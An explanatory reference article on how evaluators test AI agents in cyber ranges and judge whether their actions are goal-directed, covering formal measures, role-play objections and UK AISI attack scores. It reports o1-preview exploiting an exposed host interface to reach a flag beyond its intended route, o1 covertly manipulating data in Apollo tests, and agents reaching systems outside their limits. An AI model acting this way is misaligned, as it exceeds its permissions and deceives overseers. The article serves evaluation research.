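# Autonomous behaviour of AI agents in cyber-range tests, and how evaluators tell goal-directed action from scripted output

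## What a cyber-range test is and why its results are hard to interpret

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people practise or test attacks and defences without affecting real systems. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an interactive copy of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet and meant for training and product testing. AI evaluators now test language models in cyber ranges too. They connect a model to tools, give it an objective, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, and record what it does, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The results are evidence of how much damage a model could do if someone used it to attack a network. People also interpret them as evidence of what a model will pursue by itself, which is much harder to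 defend.

### The o1 case of 2024

An early example comes from a simpler kind of test, the capture-the-flag challenge, where the flag sits behind one deliberately vulnerable machine or program. In September 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The card describes one attempt by a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training. The target machine had failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure. The model could not connect, so it searched the network for the target and found that a configuration error had left an administrative interface of the host computer reachable. It used this interface to find the broken target and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, the model launched a modified copy of the target and got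 the flag from the copy.

OpenAI classed the episode as "reward hacking", which it described as a model finding an easier way to a goal when the task is underspecified or a bug has made the task impossible. It called the behaviour benign, the sort of troubleshooting it expects models to do, and said its infrastructure had stayed secure. But it also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in the episode. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to acquire resources and control. When the intended route to its goal was closed, the model gained access to the host machine and used that access to reach the goal.

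The log fits both descriptions, because an administrator repairing a server might issue much the same commands as an agent disposed to gather access wherever it can. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published in December for the full o1 model, reports none of the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that o1-preview had shown. This doesn't settle which description is right, since training may have changed the tendency, or the full model may not have encountered a comparable bug to exploit.

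Getting the flag does not by itself show that o1-preview chose its workaround. Evaluators would also need to know whether the model would have left the interface alone if the target had been running, looked for another route if the interface had been closed, and avoided the workaround if the prompt had forbidden it. Behaviour that changes in this way when the route to an outcome changes is goal-directed, and researchers have built formal measures on this idea. The model tried the intended route and a repair before the workaround, which is some evidence of goal-directed action. But a well-learned troubleshooting habit would produce the same order, and one run cannot show what the model would have done under other conditions.

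### One run, from prompt to flag

A cyber-range test evaluates a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that each output can be an action whose result the model then reads. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses a model's control over its own process and use of tools.

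Suppose evaluators build a network of three machines and hide a flag, a random string of characters, in a database on the third. In the prompt, they give the model its objective and the address of the first machine, and tell it that it may issue commands. The model first writes a few lines of reasoning and a command that lists the services on the first machine. It cannot run the command itself, because it only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program called the scaffold extracts the command, runs it in the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent is meant to stay) and adds the result to the transcript. The model then receives the longer transcript and writes another command.

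At the ninth step the agent finds a password in an old file. At the fifteenth it tries the password on the second machine, fails, and goes back to look for another. By the sixtieth it has reached the database and submitted the string it found there. The scorer, in this case a few lines of code, compares that string with the stored one and records a success.

The agent looked for a password as a subgoal of its assigned task, though nobody had told it to. Such subgoals are ordinary. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research on scheming by AI systems, grants that agents already form goals no human gave them, because they generate useful intermediate states while solving a problem. A coding agent may decide to download a software library, for example. An uninstructed subgoal is therefore not by itself a sign that an agent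 has departed from its assignment.

Real tests are longer and the settings matter more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reused data from a range called The Last Ones. In this range, the agent must steal data from a protected database inside a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so that the scorer can give credit for partial progress. The token budget, which caps all the text the model reads and writes in a run, went up to 100 million, compared with 50 million for single-flag challenges. No model can hold that much text at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary written by the model, and late in a long run the agent relies on these summaries for what it did earlier.

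A score from such a test depends on the token budget and the scaffold (the program wrapped around the model) as well as on the model itself. McFadyen and colleagues point out that with a small budget, a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. The scaffold can matter as much. The December system card reports how o1 did on a suite of multi-step tasks run by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities. With a simple scaffold, o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. It did better with a slightly adapted scaffold that, among other changes, had it select from six options at each step. Even then, METR attributed about 70 per cent of the failures it observed to probably spurious causes, such as misuse of the tools. Some of what looks like an agent's persistence or good judgement may come from the scaffold.

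### Four meanings of "scripted"

People who play down a striking transcript usually say the model was only following a script. That can mean four different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

In the most literal sense, a script is a hard-coded attack program, such as a computer worm, that follows the steps its author wrote in a fixed order. A language-model agent as a whole works differently, because its next command depends on text it has just read. But it can call hard-coded programs as tools, so a stretch of impressive activity in a transcript may come from one conventional scanner. Evaluators can find out by reading the code of the scaffold and the tools.

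A prompt or scaffold can also act as a script if it dictates the steps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) separates agents that merely execute predefined workflows from agents that act independently, and suggests that the former may need little oversight. Prompts can steer an agent less visibly than workflows do. Summerfield and colleagues revisit a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly set out to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher operated the browser. Wording alone can also change behaviour considerably. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, strongly urged o1 to pursue a goal and then let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. o1 covertly manipulated data in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent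 when the prompt gave the goal without the strong urging. These figures suggest that the urging explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

Memorisation also makes results hard to interpret. Many capture-the-flag challenges come from public competitions with published solutions, which a model may have read in training. OpenAI selected tasks that nobody could solve by copying textbook examples. A footnote in its September card says that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen, and that for one challenge the public solution guides showed only a harder technique. The models are very unlikely to have recited that solution from the guides, but they may have learned the easier technique elsewhere, and there is no clear line between reciting a solution and applying a learned method. The broken-target run is ambiguous in the same way. No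 guide can have covered a bug that OpenAI had not noticed, but the model may have read some of the widely available advice on what to do when a server does not respond.

The last meaning is the hardest to test. The agent may be playing a familiar part because the setting calls for it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a model trained to continue human text draws on a vast stock of characters and plots, and that a suitable prompt can make it play, for example, the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself. Hacking exercises have stock characters too. The authors prefer to compare the model to an improvising actor, since it does not commit to a role in advance, and they support this with the game of twenty questions. If a chatbot is asked to think of an object, answers questions about it, reveals it, and then regenerates that last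 answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier replies equally well, because it had not chosen one at the start. An agent's explanation of why it took an action could also be made up after the fact.

This argument may apply less to agents in a cyber range, for two reasons. First, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about the base model before any reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI trained the o1 models with a great deal of it. Training that rewards results gives a reason to expect result-seeking behaviour that text prediction alone does not. Second, they concede in a footnote that a hidden monologue would let the chatbot write its object down and so commit to it. An agent can do this in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes for itself before acting. They also admit that once role-play has real effects through tools, the difference between acting for oneself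 and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot". The difference doesn't matter to the owner of an attacked server, but it does matter to anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do in a different setting. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of an actor who plays a gangster convincingly on stage, which tells us little about how he behaves at home.

### Capability and propensity, autonomy and agency

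Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with shutdown: a model might try to avoid being switched off without knowing how to succeed, or might know how and never try unless told to. A cyber range mostly measures capability, because the evaluators have asked for the attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute says it explicitly directed Anthropic's model to attack and gave it network access, on ranges with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. We can't infer from such an attack whether the agent would attack unasked. In the o1-preview run, by contrast, OpenAI had asked for the flag but not for the route the model took, so the detour is some evidence of propensity, though from a single attempt.

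Evaluators cannot infer a system's propensities, or what it tends to do, from its capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe behaviour under pressure. Propensities also need a different statistical model. The standard model of a capability test assumes that the chance of success rises with ability, but a tendency such as risk aversion can cause failure by being either too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes a broader model that includes the standard one as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies test items for this model, each with a lower and an upper bound, and estimates a system's propensity from where its responses fall relative to those bounds. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also found that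 systems of similar capability differ in task performance in ways their propensities predict. If that holds in cyber tasks, a low range score could result from caution as well as from lack of skill.

The other pair of terms, agency and autonomy, is confused more often. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, explaining that autonomy is the only component of agency it varies. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate them in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers mean it to work without its user, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus for action. A program that has only a calculator and works through thousands of sums unattended is high in autonomy and low in agency.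 An assistant that has many tools but asks its user before each important step is high in agency and low in autonomy.

Evaluators design range tests so that nobody helps the agent during a run. The agent is therefore highly autonomous in the sense that it works without help, but so is a worm left running overnight. The score measures the agent's capability by how far it gets without help, and does not show whether it acts on goals.

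### What depends on the answer

The cause of a worrying action matters most for forecasting risk. If the prompt produced the action, it should become rare once the prompt changes. If the model was playing a role, the action should appear in settings that resemble the story it was acting out. A general tendency to get around obstacles would be worse, because it would show up wherever there are obstacles, and a more capable model would get around more of them.

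Responsibility for an agent's action also depends on where the action came from. In 2024, people at OpenAI made a configuration error that exposed the host machine, and a model trained by other people at OpenAI exploited it. If the prompt had suggested doing so, its author would bear most of the blame. Accountability is harder to trace when agents act alone for hours. Feng and colleagues pass on this worry from earlier scholars, and it became a practical one in the summer of 2026, when agents under test reached systems outside their assigned limits.

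Evaluators also have to decide what to fix. If the o1-preview workaround was routine troubleshooting caused by a broken target, they only need to close the interface and check that targets start. If the model takes any opening that leads to the flag, the next bug will produce another unplanned route, and evaluators need to state the limits of the task in the prompt. They also need to examine how an agent obtained its flag, because a scorer that checks only the string would have counted the o1-preview run as a success.

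## How goal-directed behaviour is defined and measured

Saying that o1-preview used the open interface because it led to the flag requires a definition of acting for a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, which differ mainly in the evidence they require: how well a goal predicts what the system did, what the system would have done in a changed environment, or how much of its ability it used. Some cyber-range agents count as goal-directed under one definition but not another.

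### Goals as predictions

Many of these definitions start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In the three-machine network described earlier, the agent's password fails on the second machine at the fifteenth step. An observer who assumes the agent is after the flag can correctly predict that it will look for another password, without knowing anything about the model's parameters, so on Dennett's view her assumption is justified.

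An evaluator can predict a computer worm's behaviour fairly well by assuming that it wants to spread. The worm's code predicts it better, down to the order of the steps, but nobody has comparable code for a language model. So when evaluators attribute a goal to a language-model agent because doing so helps predict its behaviour, they do it partly because they understand the agent less than the worm, which is an uncomfortable basis for a safety judgement.

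MacDermott and colleagues turned the stance into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The evaluator picks the decisions she wants to explain and a candidate goal, which she writes as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. She then builds a family of model agents that pursue this goal with every possible degree of competence. Each reaches its own level of average utility and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it contains no assumptions beyond the goal. MEG is the accuracy with which the best-fitting model agent predicts the real agent's decisions, minus the accuracy of blind guessing:

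MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here U is the candidate utility function, and π is the real agent's policy, the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Each m is a model agent, and max_m selects the one that predicts best. D is a single decision, and Pa_D is the information it depends on. The term log m(D | Pa_D) is the logarithm of the probability that m gave to the action the real agent took. |dom(D)| is the number of options, so log(1/|dom(D)|) is the score of a uniform guess. Σ_D sums over the decisions, and E_π averages over the real agent's behaviour.

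In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model agent runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

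Suppose a machine in a cyber range runs four services, and only one of them leads to the database. A worm with the right service written into its code picks it every time and gets the maximum MEG of log 4, about 1.39, even though its author made the choice. Suppose the evaluators then shuffle the services before each run and leave a clue to the right one. The worm is now right one time in four and its MEG drops to zero, while an agent that reads the clue correctly every time keeps the full 1.39. The MEG of an agent that had memorised a solution to the original network would drop too. A test on one fixed network can't distinguish the worm or the memorising agent from the agent that reads the clue.

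MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, so an agent that reliably avoids a goal can score as high as one that reliably reaches it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also have a MEG of 0.69, because neither result looks accidental. Easy goals give low values for the same reason. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. MEG with respect to the target fell as the task became easier. By the same reasoning, evaluators learn less about an agent from a flag that many routes lead to than from a flag with one difficult route.

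The result depends heavily on what the evaluator chooses to measure. An agent that always responds to a given situation in the same way has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function will favour exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. A range evaluator would have to use outcomes outside the transcript, such as which machines the agent controls. If she leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, MEG may be misleadingly low. The calculation may also be intractable in large environments, and a simulated corporate network is far larger than the grids in the paper.

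### What the agent would do in a different network

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe to argue against definitions that consider only what a system actually does. The rock blocks the water perfectly, but nobody thinks it is trying to, and it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

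They illustrate this with another mouse, which stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters lower the probability to 0.1 and the mouse can learn of the change, it starts going left. The mouse must be able to learn of the change, because even a perfect agent would keep going right if it had no way of knowing.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designer together do count as an agent, because the designer would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which stop changing when training ends. A language model's parameters don't change during a range test either, but a language-model agent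 reads the result of each command, so it can discover during a run that a password has stopped working. Evaluators can also tell it so in plain language. If it then changes its plan, it seems to satisfy the definition by itself, although training gave it the ability to adapt.

This account also depends on what evaluators record. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the causal model omits the real objective, their method will label whatever leads directly to it as the objective. An evaluator who logged the passwords an agent collected, but not whether it captured the flag, would conclude that collecting passwords was the goal.

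In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely causes. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, also destroying Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not start the fire if the money were coming anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, since he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

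An agent can also intend the intermediate steps towards its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to obtain the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready, because it could skip any step that someone else had taken care of. Range evaluators can test this by giving the agent the password it is looking for. If it stops searching, it was after the password, and if it carries on, it was after something else or following a routine. By the same reasoning, an agent whose scan crashes a server intended the crash only if it would have skipped the scan had the server already been down. Ward and colleagues prove that such behavioural tests match an agent's actual reasons, but the proof assumes a robustly optimal agent, one that still chooses the best action after its environment changes. Language-model agents make mistakes, so the proof does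 not cover them, and a failed test may be only an error by the agent.

Giving the agent the password doesn't show whether it sought the password only as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its goal only through some intermediate outcome, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the goal. For example, if administrator access is the only way to the flag, an agent whose goal is the flag will pursue that access just as an agent whose goal is the access itself would. More successful runs on that network won't distinguish the two. Evaluators have to change the network so that administrator access no longer leads to the flag, let the agent find this out, and see whether it still tries to get the access.

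### How much of its ability an agent uses

An agent that fails to find a new route to the flag may not be pursuing the flag, or it may not know how to get there. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

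GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of an agent that acts at random, and R* is the best average result possible for an agent with the same relevant capabilities. A GD of 1 means that the agent makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A GD above 1 would mean that the evaluators had underestimated its capabilities. A weak agent can therefore have a GD of 1 if it does its limited best.

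Nobody can observe R* directly, so Everitt and colleagues infer it from subtasks. Their agents stack virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. An agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, so it needs to measure each block several times.
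- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. It only has to state its answer.
- In Plan and Execute, it must also build the towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one status message in five contains a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the agent has to find out the heights by measuring.

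The researchers tested the necessary skills separately: estimating one block's height, thinking of ways to divide the blocks, evaluating them, selecting the best, and building a given arrangement. They then simulated an agent that performed each skill in the main task at the level the model had shown in the separate tests. For Information Gathering, they added the model's typical measuring errors to the true heights and calculated the height of the tower the agent would have built from the two blocks that then seemed tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

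The study tested eight models in March and April 2025: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall somewhat short only where they had to gather information, and the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went on to build a poor tower.

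Goal-directedness (GD) also differed from skill. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they built about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. The two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect builders in isolation but no better than the others at the full task, so their GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but they remained far below the level predicted from its abilities.

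Lack of effort is not the only possible explanation for a low GD. Models often do worse when their input is long, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks in sequence within a single conversation. This usually produced better results than the main task, so length does not explain most of the loss. Poor planning could also lower GD, but the logs show that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues could not exclude a competing goal. Developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly, in which case a model that stops measuring early is pursuing something other than the assigned goal.

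All eight models tested are now out of date, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented replies from the environment. According to the study, establishing goal-directedness as a trait would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The method is more useful to range evaluators than the ranking is, because many range attacks also consist of steps that can be tested separately.

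In an invented example, an agent has to find a password, use it to reach a second machine, and extract the flag from a database there. When evaluators set these steps as separate tasks, the agent succeeds at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the steps are independent, it should complete the chain at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The evaluators observe a rate of 0.18. A random agent would practically never get the flag, so R₀ is about zero and GD is 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5.

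If the true completion rate is 0.18, the agent does at least one step worse in the chain than alone, even if the steps are not independent. The chance of failing somewhere can't exceed the sum of the separate failure rates, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, so an agent that did every step as well as before would have a completion rate of at least 0.20. But 0.18 is only an estimate from nine successes in 50 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.31. This excludes the 0.36 expected if the steps were independent but not 0.20, so dependence between the steps could still explain the whole gap.

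Even if the 0.18 were exact, it would not show that the agent lacked commitment to the flag. The separate tests told the agent what to do at each step, whereas in the chain it had to work that out. It may also have run out of tokens, or lost the password when the scaffold summarised the transcript. To narrow this down, evaluators could lead the agent through the three steps in one long run, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks. If the success rate rises to 0.36, the agent can do the steps in that setting and the problem lies in how it directs itself. Evaluators still would not know whether it planned badly, gave up early or pursued some other aim.

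### Objections from role play and identity

Shanahan and colleagues would attribute the goal to a character, not to the model. In their account, a chatbot maintains a "superposition of simulacra", a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each possible continuation is one branch of a tree of stories. A cyber-range transcript would then be one branch. The same prompt might produce a careful security tester in one run and a reckless intruder in the next, and neither would reveal a goal of the model's own. Shanahan and colleagues would still allow words such as "goal", and they recommend the idea of role play because it lets us use these words without mistaking the system for a human.

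*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's character and intentions through its behaviour. The researchers treat a character as a collection of behavioural tendencies, and call it more consistent the less its scores vary between samples. To test whether a model intended an outcome, they add to the prompt that the outcome is already secured and check whether the model changes its response. For example, if a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance, they add that an ambulance is already on its way. If the model now recommends aspirin instead, they infer that it had intended the user to call the ambulance. On such multiple-choice questions, the largest models of 2024 adapted almost perfectly when the intention was to be helpful.

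The researchers also offered the models unethical ways to reach a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get his job. No model consistently chose the unethical option when the goal required it and dropped it when the goal did not. The Llama models tended to choose it in both cases. Under this definition, that is evidence against intention, because the choice did not depend on whether it served the goal.

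GPT-4 wrote the questions, and choosing from a list is very different from acting in a network for hundreds of steps. But the method answers part of the role-play objection. If a character repeatedly adapts to reach the same outcome, its behaviour is goal-directed by the causal definition, regardless of who or what is playing it. The character may still depend on the setting, and evaluators can examine how much by presenting the same network once as a hacking exercise and once as a routine inventory job.

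*Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, raises a more basic objection. It argues that before anyone can attribute goals to an agent, an observer must be able to identify the agent, which means distinguishing it from its environment, following it through a run, recognising it in another run, and describing it without contradiction. This is difficult with language models because they keep no memory between calls, their output is partly random, small changes in wording can change their behaviour considerably, and they receive all information about their surroundings as text. The paper argues that adding the earlier conversation to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because any persistence then depends on how someone selects and summarises that text. In a long cyber-range run, a subgoal could disappear because a summary left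 it out.

This objection is weaker against a claim about one run than against a claim about a model in general. Within a run, evaluators can treat the model, the scaffold and the transcript as one system, which has a memory even though the model alone does not, and apply the behavioural definitions to that system. Randomness is no obstacle either, because MEG still gave a positive value to the mouse that found the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Sensitivity to wording is a real problem, because a goal that evaluators observe with one prompt may vanish with another. The stable ranking that Everitt and colleagues found suggests that models have some lasting tendencies, but all their tasks involved blocks. Perrier and Bennett don't oppose the use of such agents, but they want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. In a range, that would mean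 repeating runs with reworded prompts before saying anything about "the model's goal".

### A working test for independent pursuit of a subgoal

The following test is this reference's own synthesis of these accounts. An agent independently pursues a subgoal if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | How evaluators can check it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody supplied the subgoal | Look for it in the prompt, the scaffold, the tool descriptions and published solutions | Someone else chose the step |
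| The subgoal serves the assigned goal | Find a path from the subgoal to the flag | A mistake, a distraction or some other goal |
| The agent finds new routes to the subgoal when blocked | Close the route it used and leave another one open | A fixed routine, or lack of skill |
| The agent drops the subgoal once it is useless | Break the link between the subgoal and the flag, and let the agent find out | A habit, or a goal pursued for its own sake |

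Evaluators can check the first two conditions from the records of a finished run, although they can rarely be sure what a model read in training. For the second, they also need to allow for the agent's beliefs. An agent may look for a password that opens nothing because it has good reason to think the password opens the database. Its reasoning trace may help, as may research that reads goals from a model's internal activations.

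Testing the last two conditions requires enough new runs to compare rates, since an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes change course for no reason. For the third, evaluators should first ask the agent to use the alternative route. If it can't do so when asked, its failure to find the route by itself is not evidence about its goals. For the fourth, evaluators have to make the password useless for reaching the flag. Giving the agent the password isn't enough, since an agent whose goal was to collect passwords might also stop searching once it had one.

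As far as OpenAI's account shows, the o1-preview run meets the first two conditions, because OpenAI had not suggested the administrative interface and access to it led to the flag. There is a little evidence for the third, because the model launched a new copy of the target after its attempted repair failed. There is no evidence for the fourth, because nobody repeated the run with an interface that was open but useless.

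An agent that meets all four conditions may still be doing only what the evaluators permitted. An agent that meets the first three but fails the fourth is more worrying, because it keeps seeking access that its task no longer needs. Evaluators could then block its route again while the access is still useless. An agent acting from habit would probably stop or repeat the failed command. If the agent instead finds another way in, it is pursuing the access for some reason other than the flag.

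## What range scores show about autonomy

Evaluators have to change the network between runs to find out whether an agent looks for new routes or drops a useless subgoal. The best-known range scores come from networks that did not change, so they are weak evidence of how agents choose their steps.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a long series of such scores, beginning with public capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI then built its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and hardly represented defensive monitoring. Its main results up to May 2026 come from two ranges: The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

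### How a run works

On both ranges, AISI gives the agent a foothold inside the network, so the test does not include breaking in from outside. On The Last Ones, the scorer records which of the 32 steps the agent has completed, but the agent does not receive this record. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, AISI told the agent only whether it had completed the whole task. The agent therefore had to judge for itself whether a password or a newly captured machine had brought it closer to the database it had to steal from.

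Nobody helps the agent during a run, but people have already chosen the objective, supplied the foothold and the tools, set the budget and built a network with at least one way through. They have also left out active defenders, which makes the attack easier and the agent's choices harder to interpret. A defender might change a stolen password or disconnect a machine halfway through, forcing the agent to find another route. On an undefended range, a route that works usually keeps working, so an agent with a good routine seldom has to depart from it.

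### From two steps to complete attacks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best run at any token budget completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

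Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. The relationship was log-linear, which means that multiplying the budget T by a given factor always adds about the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + b · log₁₀(T)

Here a and b are constants for a given model, and b is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in budget. AISI later reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens, which puts its b at about 6. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds a little under two steps. If this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need almost 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. Nobody has tested this, and the trend may well change, but it illustrates how little a larger budget can help a model that lacks some of the necessary skills.

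In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, as many as the best run in the earlier paper. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

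AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. The completions of Cooling Tower are more informative, because no model had completed it before.

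Sources differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two of ten attempts, while AISI's May post reports three. The post says its Mythos results come from a newer checkpoint, but does not explain the change to GPT-5.5's result. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because, with ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, and three with a rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps at 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so either figure puts it close to the first Mythos checkpoint.

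### What the measures track

The number of steps completed shows roughly where an agent stops, but it depends on how the designers divided up the attack. AISI estimated that the 22 steps completed in the best run in its paper would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack. The agent completed 69 per cent of the steps but only 43 per cent of the work, measured by expert time. The completed steps would take the expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the ten remaining steps about 48.

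End-to-end completion depends less on such choices, because the agent either gets the data or does not. But a run that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first, and the score does not show which route the agent took or whether it took the same route each time.

The human-time estimate is uncertain too. The paper puts the whole attack at 14 hours, while AISI's April post on Mythos Preview puts it at 20 and doesn't explain the higher figure. Both are estimates, so it would be misleading to cite "20 hours of expert work" as a measured time, and AISI acknowledges in its May post that experts differ in speed. The gap is small compared with the pace of progress, since AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 14 to 20 hours would take about two and a half months.

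AISI based the doubling estimate on a separate suite of shorter, self-contained tasks, because two ranges are too few to fit a trend. It used the suite to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens was 16 minutes. To set the task lengths, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding so often on the longest tasks that the suite could barely measure their horizons.

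AISI says it uses time horizons because they offer a measure of AI autonomy. They measure how much work an agent can complete unaided. But a task can take a person many hours because it needs a clever plan or because it involves a lot of reading and typing, and a long time horizon does not show which kind of task the agent can complete. AISI also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

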